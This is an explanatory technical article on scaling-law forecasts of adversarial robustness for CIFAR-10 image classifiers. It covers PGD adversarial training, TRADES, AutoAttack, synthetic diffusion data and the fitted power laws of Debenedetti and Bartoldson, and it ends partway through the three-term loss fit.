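# Scaling-law forecasts of a ceiling on adversarial robustness

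## Robust accuracy, adversarial training and scaling laws

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Most research on it uses image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. An attacker can make an ordinary classifier label a horse as a dog by changing the photograph's colours so slightly that most people would not notice. The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, in which developers alter the training images with new attacks at every step and train the model on the altered images. It gives partial protection, which improves with larger networks and more data.

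Researchers estimate how much adversarial robustness could improve by training many models of different sizes, fitting a formula to the results, and calculating from it what a far larger run would achieve. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known forecast of this kind, projecting that robustness on a standard test would level off near 90 percent and that getting close would take an impractical amount of computation.

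### CIFAR-10 and the attacker's limit

The standard test is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with red, green and blue values from 0 to 255 for each pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. Bartoldson and colleagues call it a "toy" dataset. It is small enough for a team to train hundreds of models on, but classifying its images accurately under adversarial attack is still an unsolved problem.

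A threat model specifies in advance what an attacker can do. Here the attacker may change each of the 3,072 numbers by at most 8 steps out of 255, up or down, which is about 3 percent of the range. A red value of 100 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. The limit applies to each number separately, so the attacker can change all of them by the full amount at once. The largest single change in a list of changes δ is its L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, hence the name "L-infinity limit of 8/255". The attacker also knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can calculate which changes will do the most damage.

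Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attacker has altered them within the limit. An image counts as misclassified if even one permitted alteration causes an error. The attacker may also leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. On RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this task, a network with ordinary training scores 94.78 percent clean and 0.0 percent robust.

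Researchers cannot measure robust accuracy exactly by testing every permitted version of an image. Even counting only whole steps, most of the numbers in an image have 17 permitted values, which gives something like 10^3,780 versions per image. A few networks have mathematical proofs of robustness, but they score far lower. For the rest, researchers run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. The published figure is therefore an upper estimate, which a better attack can only reduce.

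### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the problem the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f the network with weights θ, and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. In the inner part, the attacker searches for the permitted change δ that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer part, the developer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average over all images.

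For the inner part Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step of it is

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ gives, for each of the 3,072 numbers, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. PGD keeps only the sign and moves every number by the same amount α in that direction. The operation "proj" then returns any number that has passed the limit to the limit. Suppose a red value started at 100, a random starting change has put it at 105, and α is 2. If the loss rises with more red, the next step gives 107. The step after that gives 109, which the projection returns to the limit of 108.

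In adversarial training, the developer attacks a batch of images, adjusts the weights to do better on the attacked versions, and then attacks the next batch with the new weights. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked each image with ten PGD steps, using a step size α of 2/255, and estimated that a training step took about nine times as much compute as in ordinary training.

A model trained on weak attacks may fail against strong ones, so it matters whether PGD comes close to the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They also found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label, while larger ones reached lower worst-case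 loss. Their CIFAR-10 network had 87.3 percent accuracy on clean images and 45.8 percent against a 20-step PGD attack.

### The TRADES loss

Making a classifier more robust tends to lower its clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, illustrate this with a line divided into segments with alternating labels, each as long as the furthest the attacker can move a point. A classifier that labels every segment correctly is right on all clean points but wrong on all attacked ones, because the attacker can always push a point into a neighbouring segment. A classifier that gives every point the same label scores 50 percent on both.

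Robust error has two parts: images that the model gets wrong without any attack, and images that it gets right until someone attacks them. In a strong recent network, the second part accounts for most of the error. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, reached 93.25 percent clean and 70.69 percent robust accuracy. Of every 100 test images, their network got about 7 wrong without an attack and about 23 more wrong under attack.

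The TRADES loss of Zhang and colleagues has one term for each part:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The right-hand term penalises any change in the predicted probabilities under attack. It measures that change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and does not use the correct label y. The weight β sets the balance between the terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on a small network, robust accuracy rose from 26.5 to 50.6 percent and clean accuracy fell from 91.3 to 81.7 percent.

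Bartoldson and colleagues trained with β = 5 and fitted their formulas to this same blended loss, measured on attacked test images. A lower value can therefore come from better clean performance as well as more stable predictions.

### AutoAttack and 40-step PGD

By 2020 many published defences had failed against attacks stronger than the ones their inventors had tried. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the trouble to plain PGD, whose fixed step size is often a poor choice. PGD also usually relies on the cross-entropy loss, and when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss can be so small that it rounds to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. They showed this on one CIFAR-10 model by dividing its output scores by a constant, which changes none of the model's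 decisions, and PGD then fooled the model on far more images.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

- an improved PGD on cross-entropy, which halves its step size when progress stalls;
- the same method on a loss that is immune to rescaling, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that flips the decision;
- Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients at all.

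AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as lost if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components, and for all but one the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them, and one defence fell from 66.9 to 26.9 percent. Models from straightforward adversarial training typically lost around 3 points. RobustBench ranks its entries by AutoAttack accuracy, corrected where someone has found a stronger attack.

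AutoAttack takes a lot of computation. With Croce and Hein's settings, an image that survives to the end has gone through 1,900 gradient steps and a further 5,000 queries. Scoring hundreds of models, many times each during training, requires a faster attack, and the common choice is PGD with 40 steps (PGD-40). Bartoldson and colleagues ran it on a loss that compares the score of the correct class directly with that of the strongest wrong one, which avoids the rounding problem. They report that PGD-40 accuracies tend to be about 1 point higher than AutoAttack's.

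The forecast's curves use accuracy under PGD-40, while the leaderboard records use AutoAttack, so a predicted 75 percent corresponds to a leaderboard score of about 74. Nobody knows whether the difference stays at one percentage point for models much more robust than any that exist.

### Synthetic training images and FID

CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough for high clean accuracy but far too few for robustness. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved a version of this for an idealised problem where the two classes are overlapping Gaussian clouds of points in d dimensions. One example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of d, whatever the learning method. CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072, which has a square root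 of about 55, though photographs are not Gaussian clouds and the theorem doesn't specify its constants.

Their experiment on real images is more direct evidence. A wide residual network, the type most CIFAR-10 robustness work uses, learned to classify attacked training images almost perfectly but scored 47 percent on attacked test images. It had in effect memorised its training set, and the obvious remedy is more training images.

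Since 2021 the extra images have come mostly from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture through a series of small corrections. Wang and colleagues used one trained only on CIFAR-10 images. It generates pictures of a requested class, so each picture comes with a label. Their largest network reached 65.54 percent robust accuracy with 1 million synthetic images, 67.92 percent with 5 million, and 70.69 percent with 50 million. They also trained longer on the larger sets, so the gain is not due only to the extra images. An earlier network of the same design, trained without synthetic images, had reached 57.14 percent.

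Better generators help too, even when people cannot see the improvement. Wang and colleagues describe the output of their generator and of its predecessor as visually indistinguishable, yet the switch alone raised robust accuracy at 1 million images by more than a point, with half as many passes of training. To put a number on such differences they used the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. One runs the real and the synthetic images through Inception, an existing image-recognition network, and records the activations in one of its late layers. FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of these activations for the real (r) and the synthetic (s) images:

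$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_s\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_s-2\,(\Sigma_r\Sigma_s)^{1/2}\Big)$$

A lower FID is better. An FID of zero means that the two sets of statistics are identical, but the images may still not be equally useful for training. The older generator had an FID of 3.17. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) reduced it to 1.79 with the class-conditional version of its model. Bartoldson and colleagues also deliberately generated worse images, with FIDs up to 35.54, to see how image quality affects robustness.

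### Power laws, floors and extrapolation

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to finished training runs, that predicts a model's loss or accuracy from its size, the amount of data or the compute used to train it. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) fits an early scaling law for robustness and cites earlier ones for image classification, translation and language modelling. Developers of language models also use these formulas to decide how to split a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data.

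Scaling-law forecasts usually use a power law, in which multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. In a made-up example, models of sizes 1, 4 and 16, in any unit, have losses close to 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0. The pure power law 1.5 × N^−0.146, where N is model size, fits these losses well, and so does 0.5 + N^−0.25, a power law plus a constant.

| Model size N | Pure power law | Power law plus floor of 0.5 |
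|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 65,536 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The constant 0.5 is the loss floor, usually written E. The remainder, N^−0.25, is the reducible loss, and halving it in this example requires a model 16 times as large. Predicting the loss at size 8 is interpolation because 8 is within the measured range, and the two formulas give 1.11 and 1.09. Predicting it at 65,536 is extrapolation, and the formulas' predictions differ there by almost a factor of two. If the three measurements were slightly noisy, they would not be enough to determine which formula is right.

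Real fits for robustness add a term for dataset size, but the difficulty is the same. A floor in the loss implies a ceiling in robust accuracy, because accuracy rises as loss falls. No training run reaches the floor, so researchers have to extrapolate its value from the shape of the curve over the measured range, assuming that the chosen formula holds far beyond it.

The best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is near 100 percent, while the best robust accuracy is in the low to mid 70s. The top entry on RobustBench reaches 73.71 percent. Much of the progress since Mądry and colleagues' 45.8 percent has come from larger networks and more images. Can more of both close the gap, where would the improvement stop, and what resources would it take to get there?

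## Fitting robust accuracy to compute alone

The simplest formula for forecasting robust accuracy has training compute as its only input. It is a curve fitted to the best robust accuracy found at each level of compute. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted such a curve in December 2023 using 320 CIFAR-10 networks, which took more than ten thousand GPU hours to train.

### The 320 runs

The runs cover every combination of a few choices:

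- four sizes of WideResNet, from WideResNet-28-10 with 36 million parameters to WideResNet-70-16 with 266 million;
- two activation functions, the nonlinear steps between a network's layers (ReLU and the smoother GELU);
- two losses, TRADES and the plain worst-case loss of Mądry and colleagues;
- training attacks of 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 steps;
- 100 passes through the data, or 400 passes with weight averaging, where the final model is a running average of the weights;
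- CIFAR-10 images alone, or with 1 million synthetic images added.

These options multiply to exactly 320, so each recipe had one run. A single run doesn't show how much a score varies by chance, and Debenedetti and colleagues list the lack of confidence intervals among their study's limitations.

They used PGD-40 accuracy on part of the test set to decide when to stop each run early, and then measured AutoAttack accuracy. Their compute count covers all of training except the checks after each pass. It also leaves out the compute for generating the synthetic images, which they considered negligible. Compute varied roughly a hundredfold across the runs.

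They then divided the compute range into 19 equal bins, kept the run with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted a pure power law to these 19 points:

$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,a}, \qquad C = 50.86,\quad a = 0.01$$

The fit has an R² of 0.76, so the curve accounts for about three quarters of the variation among the 19 best scores. Debenedetti and colleagues presented the work at an ICLR 2024 workshop and released their code and data.

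### Reading the exponent

With a = 0.01, ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023. A network at 60 percent would rise to 61.4 percent. A hundredfold increase, about the whole range of the experiment, would add less than 3 points. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that scaling compute is "neither effective nor efficient" as a route to robustness. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) drew a similar lesson from the vision experiments, that scale alone is not a full solution.

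The exponent a has only one significant digit, so 0.01 could stand for anything from 0.005 to 0.015. This matters little for a tenfold increase in compute, which would raise accuracy from 60 percent by between 0.7 and 2.1 points. It matters much more when estimating the compute needed to reach a given score. Going from accuracy p to accuracy q takes (q/p)^(1/a) times as much compute, and a small change in a makes a large change in 1/a.

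| Target, starting from 60 percent | a = 0.005 | a = 0.01 | a = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 percent | 9 million times | 3,000 times | 210 times |
| 70 percent | 2 × 10^13 times | 5 million times | 29,000 times |
| 90 percent | 2 × 10^35 times | 4 × 10^17 times | 5 × 10^11 times |

All three columns agree with the published exponent, but their estimates for 70 percent differ by a factor of nearly a billion, even before accounting for noise in the 19 points.

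### The unit behind C

Debenedetti and colleagues write "FLOPs" in the formula without a unit, and C can't be interpreted without one. The size of their largest run can be used to check the unit. One forward pass of WideResNet-70-16, in which the network classifies a single image, takes 77.6 billion operations. They count a backward pass, which computes gradients, as two forward passes, so ten attack steps and the weight update come to about 35 forward passes per image. Training makes 400 passes through 50,000 images, for a total of roughly 5 × 10^19 operations.

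With compute in single operations, the formula gives this run a robust accuracy of 80 percent, but none of the 320 networks got above 60.14 percent. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because a curve that passes through 60 percent at 5 × 10^19 would need an exponent of 0.0036, which does not round to 0.01. The formula gives 65 percent with compute in billions of operations and 61 percent with compute in trillions. Trillions fit best, but billions would also work if the unrounded exponent were about 0.0067.

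The fits for electricity and emissions are a second check on the unit of compute. Debenedetti and colleagues sampled the power draw of their GPUs during training and multiplied it by the training time. They added 58 percent for cooling and other overheads, and assumed a price of 12 cents and emissions of 566 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. Training a large network for 400 passes with ten-step TRADES took more than 16 days on four Nvidia V100 GPUs. At about 300 watts per GPU, that comes to about 730 kilowatt-hours with overheads, or about $90 and 400 kilograms of CO2. Their power law for both quantities has an exponent of 0.95 and a constant of 7.0 × 10^-6. With compute in trillions, it gives about 140 for the largest run, which is the right order of magnitude for either dollars or kilograms. With compute in billions, it gives about 100,000, which would make sense only as grams.

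Both of these fits have an R² of 0.95, far better than the fit for accuracy. This is expected, because GPUs of one type use energy almost in proportion to the work they do. Using ten times the compute takes about nine times the electricity and raises accuracy by the 1.4 points given above.

### What a pure power law cannot represent

The formula has no ceiling. Starting from 60 percent, it passes 100 percent after about a 10^22-fold increase in compute. Nobody will ever train such a network, but the curve has the wrong shape long before that. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies accuracy by the same factor, so the predicted gain grows from 1.4 points at 60 percent to 2.1 points at 90 percent. Real gains must eventually shrink, because robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

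The formula also fails at low compute. C, the robust accuracy it predicts at one unit of compute, is 51 percent, while guessing among ten classes would get about 10 percent. If the unit is a trillion operations, it covers about 95 forward passes of the smallest network, enough to train on perhaps a dozen images. The formula describes the two orders of magnitude of compute that the runs cover, but a straight line against the logarithm of compute would have described them about as well.

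The 19 points also come from different recipes. The winner in one bin may use TRADES with synthetic images and the winner in the next may not, so part of the rise along the curve could reflect better recipes instead of more compute. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the choice of loss and weight averaging changed the scores a good deal when there were no synthetic images. With synthetic images, those choices mattered less, network size mattered more, and accuracy grew faster with compute. A single exponent fitted to all 320 runs doesn't capture this difference in growth.

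The most serious problem with extrapolating from these runs is probably that none used more than 1 million synthetic images. Wang and colleagues had already reached 70.69 percent with 50 million. A few months later, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71 percent with far more synthetic data and over 10^21 FLOPs, some 20 times the compute of the largest run here. Under the formula, going from 60.14 to 73.71 percent would have taken about 700 million times as much compute. The curve reasonably summarizes what extra compute does for a fixed set of recipes with little data, but it is not a forecast for the field.

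### A recipe that scored 3.7 points lower

One of the 320 recipes copied a published one by Gowal and colleagues: WideResNet-70-16 with GELU, 1 million synthetic images, ten-step TRADES, 400 passes and weight averaging. The original paper reported 63.58 percent AutoAttack accuracy, but Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92 percent. They had written their training code from scratch on top of timm, a public library of image models, working from the papers and the released code. They rechecked the architecture and settings but could not find the cause of the gap.

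They took this as a sign that leading methods depend on brittle details of the training setup. An undiscovered bug in their own code may also have lowered many of the scores, in which case C would be too low but the exponent could still be about right.

In either case, the gap of 3.7 points is larger than the fitted curve's rise over its hundredfold range. By the same formula, it corresponds to about a 375-fold increase in compute. This recipe is also at the top of the compute range, yet the best of the 320 runs scored 0.2 points higher with no more compute.

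### Predicting robustness from the recipe

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to predict a network's AutoAttack accuracy from its training recipe, without training it. They used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The inputs were the number of parameters, the number of attack steps, and whether the run used synthetic data, the GELU activation, the TRADES loss and weight averaging. They fitted 50 trees to 70 percent of the runs and tested the predictions on the other 30 percent. They report that the predictions were highly accurate. The most useful inputs were synthetic data, the loss and the number of parameters.

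This could save a team from training every combination in a grid. But almost every held-out recipe closely resembled runs used for fitting, often differing in only one setting, so the test measured interpolation. Decision trees also cannot extrapolate. They sort each input into ranges, so a network ten times larger than WideResNet-70-16 would fall into the same range and get the same prediction.

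### An earlier fit with a broken power law

A formula with a limit built in already existed. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, fitted error rates instead of accuracies, using a power law whose slope can change. With one change of slope, or "break", it is

$$y = y_\infty + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

Here y is the error rate and x is the quantity that grows, such as compute. The reducible part of the error falls as x^(−c₀) well below the break point d, where the large bracket is close to 1, and as x^(−(c₀+c₁)) well above it. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and b sets the overall height. The constant y∞ is the floor on the error rate, so a y∞ of 10 percent would mean an accuracy ceiling of 90 percent.

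In an appendix, Caballero and colleagues applied the formula to adversarial robustness, using data from *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019). Xie and Yuille trained networks of increasing depth on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit, but had to make the network assign each image to a randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder than causing just any error, so the scores are not directly comparable with those on CIFAR-10.

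| Network | PGD-20 accuracy | PGD-2000 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 50.3 | 42.2 |
| ResNet-200 | 51.4 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-338 | 53.2 | 44.6 |
| ResNet-518 | 54.4 | 46.2 |
| ResNet-638 | 54.8 | 46.7 |

The number in each network's name is its layer count. Caballero and colleagues fitted the error under the 20-step attack against the FLOPs of one forward pass. All five networks went through the same number of training passes with 30-step attacks, so their training compute is proportional to those FLOPs.

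Only depth changes in this series, and robust accuracy climbs much faster than in the CIFAR-10 fit. With depth as a rough stand-in for FLOPs, a pure power law through the first and last PGD-20 scores has an exponent of about 0.06, six times the 0.01 of Debenedetti and colleagues. Xie and Yuille found that going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points against the 2,000-step attack but only 0.5 points to the clean accuracy of networks with standard training. Debenedetti and colleagues had argued that compute helps adversarial training less than standard training. On ImageNet at these depths it helped adversarial training more, because the accuracy of networks with standard training had nearly stopped improving by 200 layers.

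Caballero and colleagues report that their formula extrapolates this curve accurately, but the test is weak. With one break, the formula has six constants. The table has five points, and they held back at least one to check the prediction, which left at most four for the fit. Many different curves pass through four points. The deepest network's error is also only 0.4 points below that of the next deepest, so even a forecast of no change would have been close.

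The PGD-20 scores seem to level off, with the gain per doubling of depth falling from 2.8 points to 2.4, 1.9 and 1.3. Against the stronger attack, the gains are 4.0, 1.1, 2.6 and 1.7 points, with no clear trend. Accuracy against that attack is also about 8 points lower at every depth, so a ceiling estimated from the PGD-20 curve would be too high. All such fits are also subject to a warning from Caballero and colleagues that no current method can predict the curve past a sharp break if the break lies far enough beyond the largest run.

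## Fitting loss to model size and dataset size

The compute of a training run is roughly proportional to the size of the network times the number of images it sees. A large network trained on few images can therefore use as much compute as a small network trained on many, and a curve fitted to compute alone predicts the same loss for both. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of up to five sizes, measured the loss on attacked test images, and fitted a formula with separate terms for network size and dataset size.

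### The 233 runs

The largest of the eight networks has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest:

| WideResNet | 28-4 | 40-4 | 82-4 | 28-12 | 58-12 | 82-12 | 70-16 | 82-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 6 | 9 | 20 | 53 | 122 | 178 | 267 | 316 |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained on images from seven sources of different quality, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. They generated 100 million images from each of four sources and trained every network on 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million of them. From each of the other three, they generated 30 million and trained on 5, 10 and 30 million. This gave 232 runs, and they added one on 300 million images pooled from the three best sources. Compute varied about a thousandfold across the grid, compared with roughly a hundredfold across the 320 runs of Debenedetti and colleagues.

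The scaling runs used most of the training recipe from Wang and colleagues but changed the mix of training images. In the earlier record run, a fifth of the images in every batch were real, so each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images appeared about 400 times. The scaling runs used only synthetic images, and each appeared about once.

Language-model researchers had designed their runs the same way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, almost always on text the model had not seen before. Their work is usually called the Chinchilla study, after the model they built to test its conclusions. When a model passes through the data once, the number of training examples it sees equals the number of distinct examples, so a single quantity D can stand for both.

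Wang and colleagues varied the number of distinct synthetic images and the training length separately. With training length fixed at 20 million images seen, raising the number of distinct images from 1 million to 50 million improved a WideResNet-28-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.35 to 64.53 percent. With 20 million distinct images, training six times as long raised it from 63.69 to 67.31 percent. A formula fitted to single-pass runs describes what happens when both numbers grow together.

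Some images were repeated in what was meant to be a single pass. Because each batch had a fixed size, a nominal pass of 50,000 images contained 51,200, and a run on 5 million images used 120,000 of them twice. The computing centre also stopped every job after 12 hours, and a restarted job drew its images in a new random order. Bartoldson and colleagues compared training with and without this kind of repetition and found no notable difference.

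Each combination had one run. The noise is probably small, since Wang and colleagues trained one network five times and got a robust accuracy of 63.35 percent with a spread of 0.12 points. A subtler problem is that Bartoldson and colleagues chose batch sizes and learning rates in preliminary runs by accuracy on attacked test images, then measured the scaling runs on the same test set. They used a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 0.3 for datasets of up to 10 million images, and 2,048 and 0.2 for larger ones.

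Bartoldson and colleagues recorded the test loss (TRADES, under PGD-40) many times during each run, more than 9,000 times in all.

### Counting the cost of one image

The estimate that an adversarial training step takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one comes from counting forward passes. Bartoldson and colleagues count a gradient with respect to the image as about one extra forward pass and a gradient with respect to the weights as about two.

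| Part of one training step | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|
| Predict the clean image, for use in the attack | 1 |
| Ten PGD steps, each with a prediction and an image gradient | 20 |
| Predict the clean and the attacked image, for the TRADES loss | 2 |
| Weight gradient through both predictions | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

Ordinary training needs one prediction and one weight gradient, which together take 3 passes. The code computes the clean prediction twice, and reusing it would save one of the 27 passes. Debenedetti and colleagues counted 35 passes because they also counted two for each image gradient, so compute figures from the two studies differ by about 30 percent for the same run.

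To turn passes into operations, one needs to know how much work a forward pass takes per parameter. Bartoldson and colleagues measured it with a software counter and arrived at

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822 \times N \times D$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images.

The number follows from the structure of a WideResNet. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of the image. The network has three stages, which work on grids of 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8, or 1,024, 256 and 64 positions. Each stage has twice as many channels as the one before, so its layers have four times as many parameters. Out of every 21 parameters, 1 is therefore in the first stage, 4 are in the second and 16 are in the third. The network uses each parameter an average of (1 × 1,024 + 4 × 256 + 16 × 64) / 21 ≈ 146 times per image. Each use is a multiplication and an addition,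 and 146 × 2 × 27 ≈ 7,900.

This average does not depend on depth or width, so the same constant works for all eight networks. Bartoldson and colleagues report that it was never off by more than 1 percent in their measurements. A separate count gives a similar value. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) lists 38.8 billion multiply-and-add operations for a forward pass of WideResNet-70-16, which works out to about 7,850 per parameter for a training image.

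Training compute for a language model is usually estimated as 6 × N × D, where D is the number of tokens (word fragments). The model uses each parameter once per token, and training takes 3 passes. The coefficient of 7,822 is about 1,300 times as large because the attack adds a factor of 9 and the repeated use of weights across the image adds a factor of about 145.

The count includes the compute for training but not for generating the images. Debenedetti and colleagues could reasonably leave out the generation compute because they reused 1 million images for hundreds of passes. Each scaling run used each image only once. The better generators took about 20 steps per image, each with at least one forward pass through the generating network, which may not be small compared with 27 passes through a classifier. All eight networks shared the same images, though, so the generation compute is divided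 among them.

### Approach 1: the lowest loss at each level of compute

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their data in three ways. Approach 1, which comes from the Chinchilla study, plots the test loss of every run for one image source against the compute that run has used so far. Plotting the lowest loss at each level of compute gives a curve called the envelope.

They read the envelope at 1,000 levels of compute, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and discarded every level at which a run with less compute had reached a lower loss. For each remaining level they recorded the lowest loss, the size of the network that achieved it and the number of images. They then fitted a power law to each of these three quantities.

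For images from PFGM++, a generator with an FID of 1.76, the best network size grows as FLOPs^0.56 and the best dataset size as FLOPs^0.43. With ten times the compute, the best network is about 3.6 times as large and the best dataset has about 2.7 times as many images. For the worst images the exponents are 0.73 and 0.27, so most of the extra compute should go into the network, presumably because adding more poor images helps little. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents of 0.50 and 0.50 for language models, and the exponents for images get closer to that even split as image quality improves.

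The method requires few assumptions, but its data are coarse. The best network at any budget can only be one of eight sizes, so the power law for N is fitted to values that change in steps. Points taken from the middle of a run are also biased. The learning rate falls to near zero over a run, and much of the improvement comes late, so a long run that has used half its budget looks worse than a shorter run that has finished on the same compute. Discarding compute levels that bring no improvement removes some of this bias.

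Approach 1 also has no floor. Its pure power law for the PFGM++ images predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 FLOPs. The formula with a floor, which Bartoldson and colleagues call Approach 2, predicts 0.61 for the same images and compute, and its floor for those images is 0.56. Approach 1's envelope curve therefore falls below Approach 2's floor, although both formulas describe the measured runs. Approach 1 also needs a new fit for each image source.

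### A formula with three terms

Approach 2 starts from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed for language models:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here L is the loss, and A, B, E, α and β are constants to be fitted. E is the loss floor, and the two fractions make up the reducible loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. They interpret A/N^α as the extra loss of the best possible network with N parameters, and B/D^β as the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. Theory offers rough guidance for the exponents. For simple two-layer networks, the model term should shrink as N^−0.5, and for training with a single pass, the data term cannot in general shrink faster than D^−0.5.

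Only part of this reasoning applies to images. Bartoldson and colleagues kept the single pass, which the argument about the data term requires. The floor needs a different explanation, since nearly every CIFAR-10 photograph has one clear label and the best networks classify almost all unperturbed images correctly. Adding the two terms also assumes that extra images help a small network as much as a large one.

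Model size enters only as a parameter count, which is also a simplification. Huang and colleagues trained more than 1,200 networks adversarially and found that at equal FLOPs, deep, narrow networks are more robust than wide, shallow ones. Redistributing depth and width in WideResNets raised robust accuracy by about 2 points with half the parameters. The constants A and α therefore describe the WideResNets in the grid and would differ for networks with a better distribution of depth and width.

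### The fitted constants and the dropped runs

To find the constants, Bartoldson and colleagues compared the logarithm of the predicted loss with the logarithm of the measured loss for each run. They wanted to make the total of the Huber function over these differences r as small as possible:

$$H(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le \delta \\ \delta\left(|r| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) & \text{if } |r| > \delta \end{cases} \qquad \delta = 0.001$$

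A difference of 0.001 in logarithms is an error of 0.1 percent. The penalty grows with the square of the error up to that threshold, δ, and linearly beyond it. An error of 5 percent therefore counts about 100 times as much as an error of 0.1 percent, rather than 2,500 times as much, as it would with squared errors. This keeps a few badly fitting runs from dominating the result. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that a larger δ made their formula overfit the runs that used the least compute and predict the larger runs poorly.

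They minimised this total with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that moves downhill using the slope and an estimate of the curvature from its recent steps. It can stop at a minimum that isn't the lowest, so they ran it from all 3,125 combinations of five starting values for each of the five constants and kept the best result.

These five constants were fitted to 40 runs on the best image source, with eight networks each trained on five dataset sizes. Two more constants, fitted afterwards to runs on other sources, adjust B and E for image quality. The values below are for images of perfect quality (an FID of 0). The table also gives the Chinchilla study's constants.

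| Fit | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 robustness, as used for the forecast | 6.69 | 0.24 | 9.89 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 robustness, no runs dropped | 7.6 | 0.25 | 9.70 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Language models | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.69 |

For a network with 100 million parameters trained on 100 million perfect images, the model term is 6.69 / 10^1.92 = 0.080 and the data term is 9.89 / 10^1.84 = 0.143. The predicted loss is 0.703, and the floor makes up more than two thirds of it. Ten times as many images would lower the predicted loss by 0.059, and ten times as many parameters would lower it by 0.034.

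Because the exponents are small, halving the model term takes 18 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 20 times as many images. For language models, the corresponding factors are about 8 and 12.

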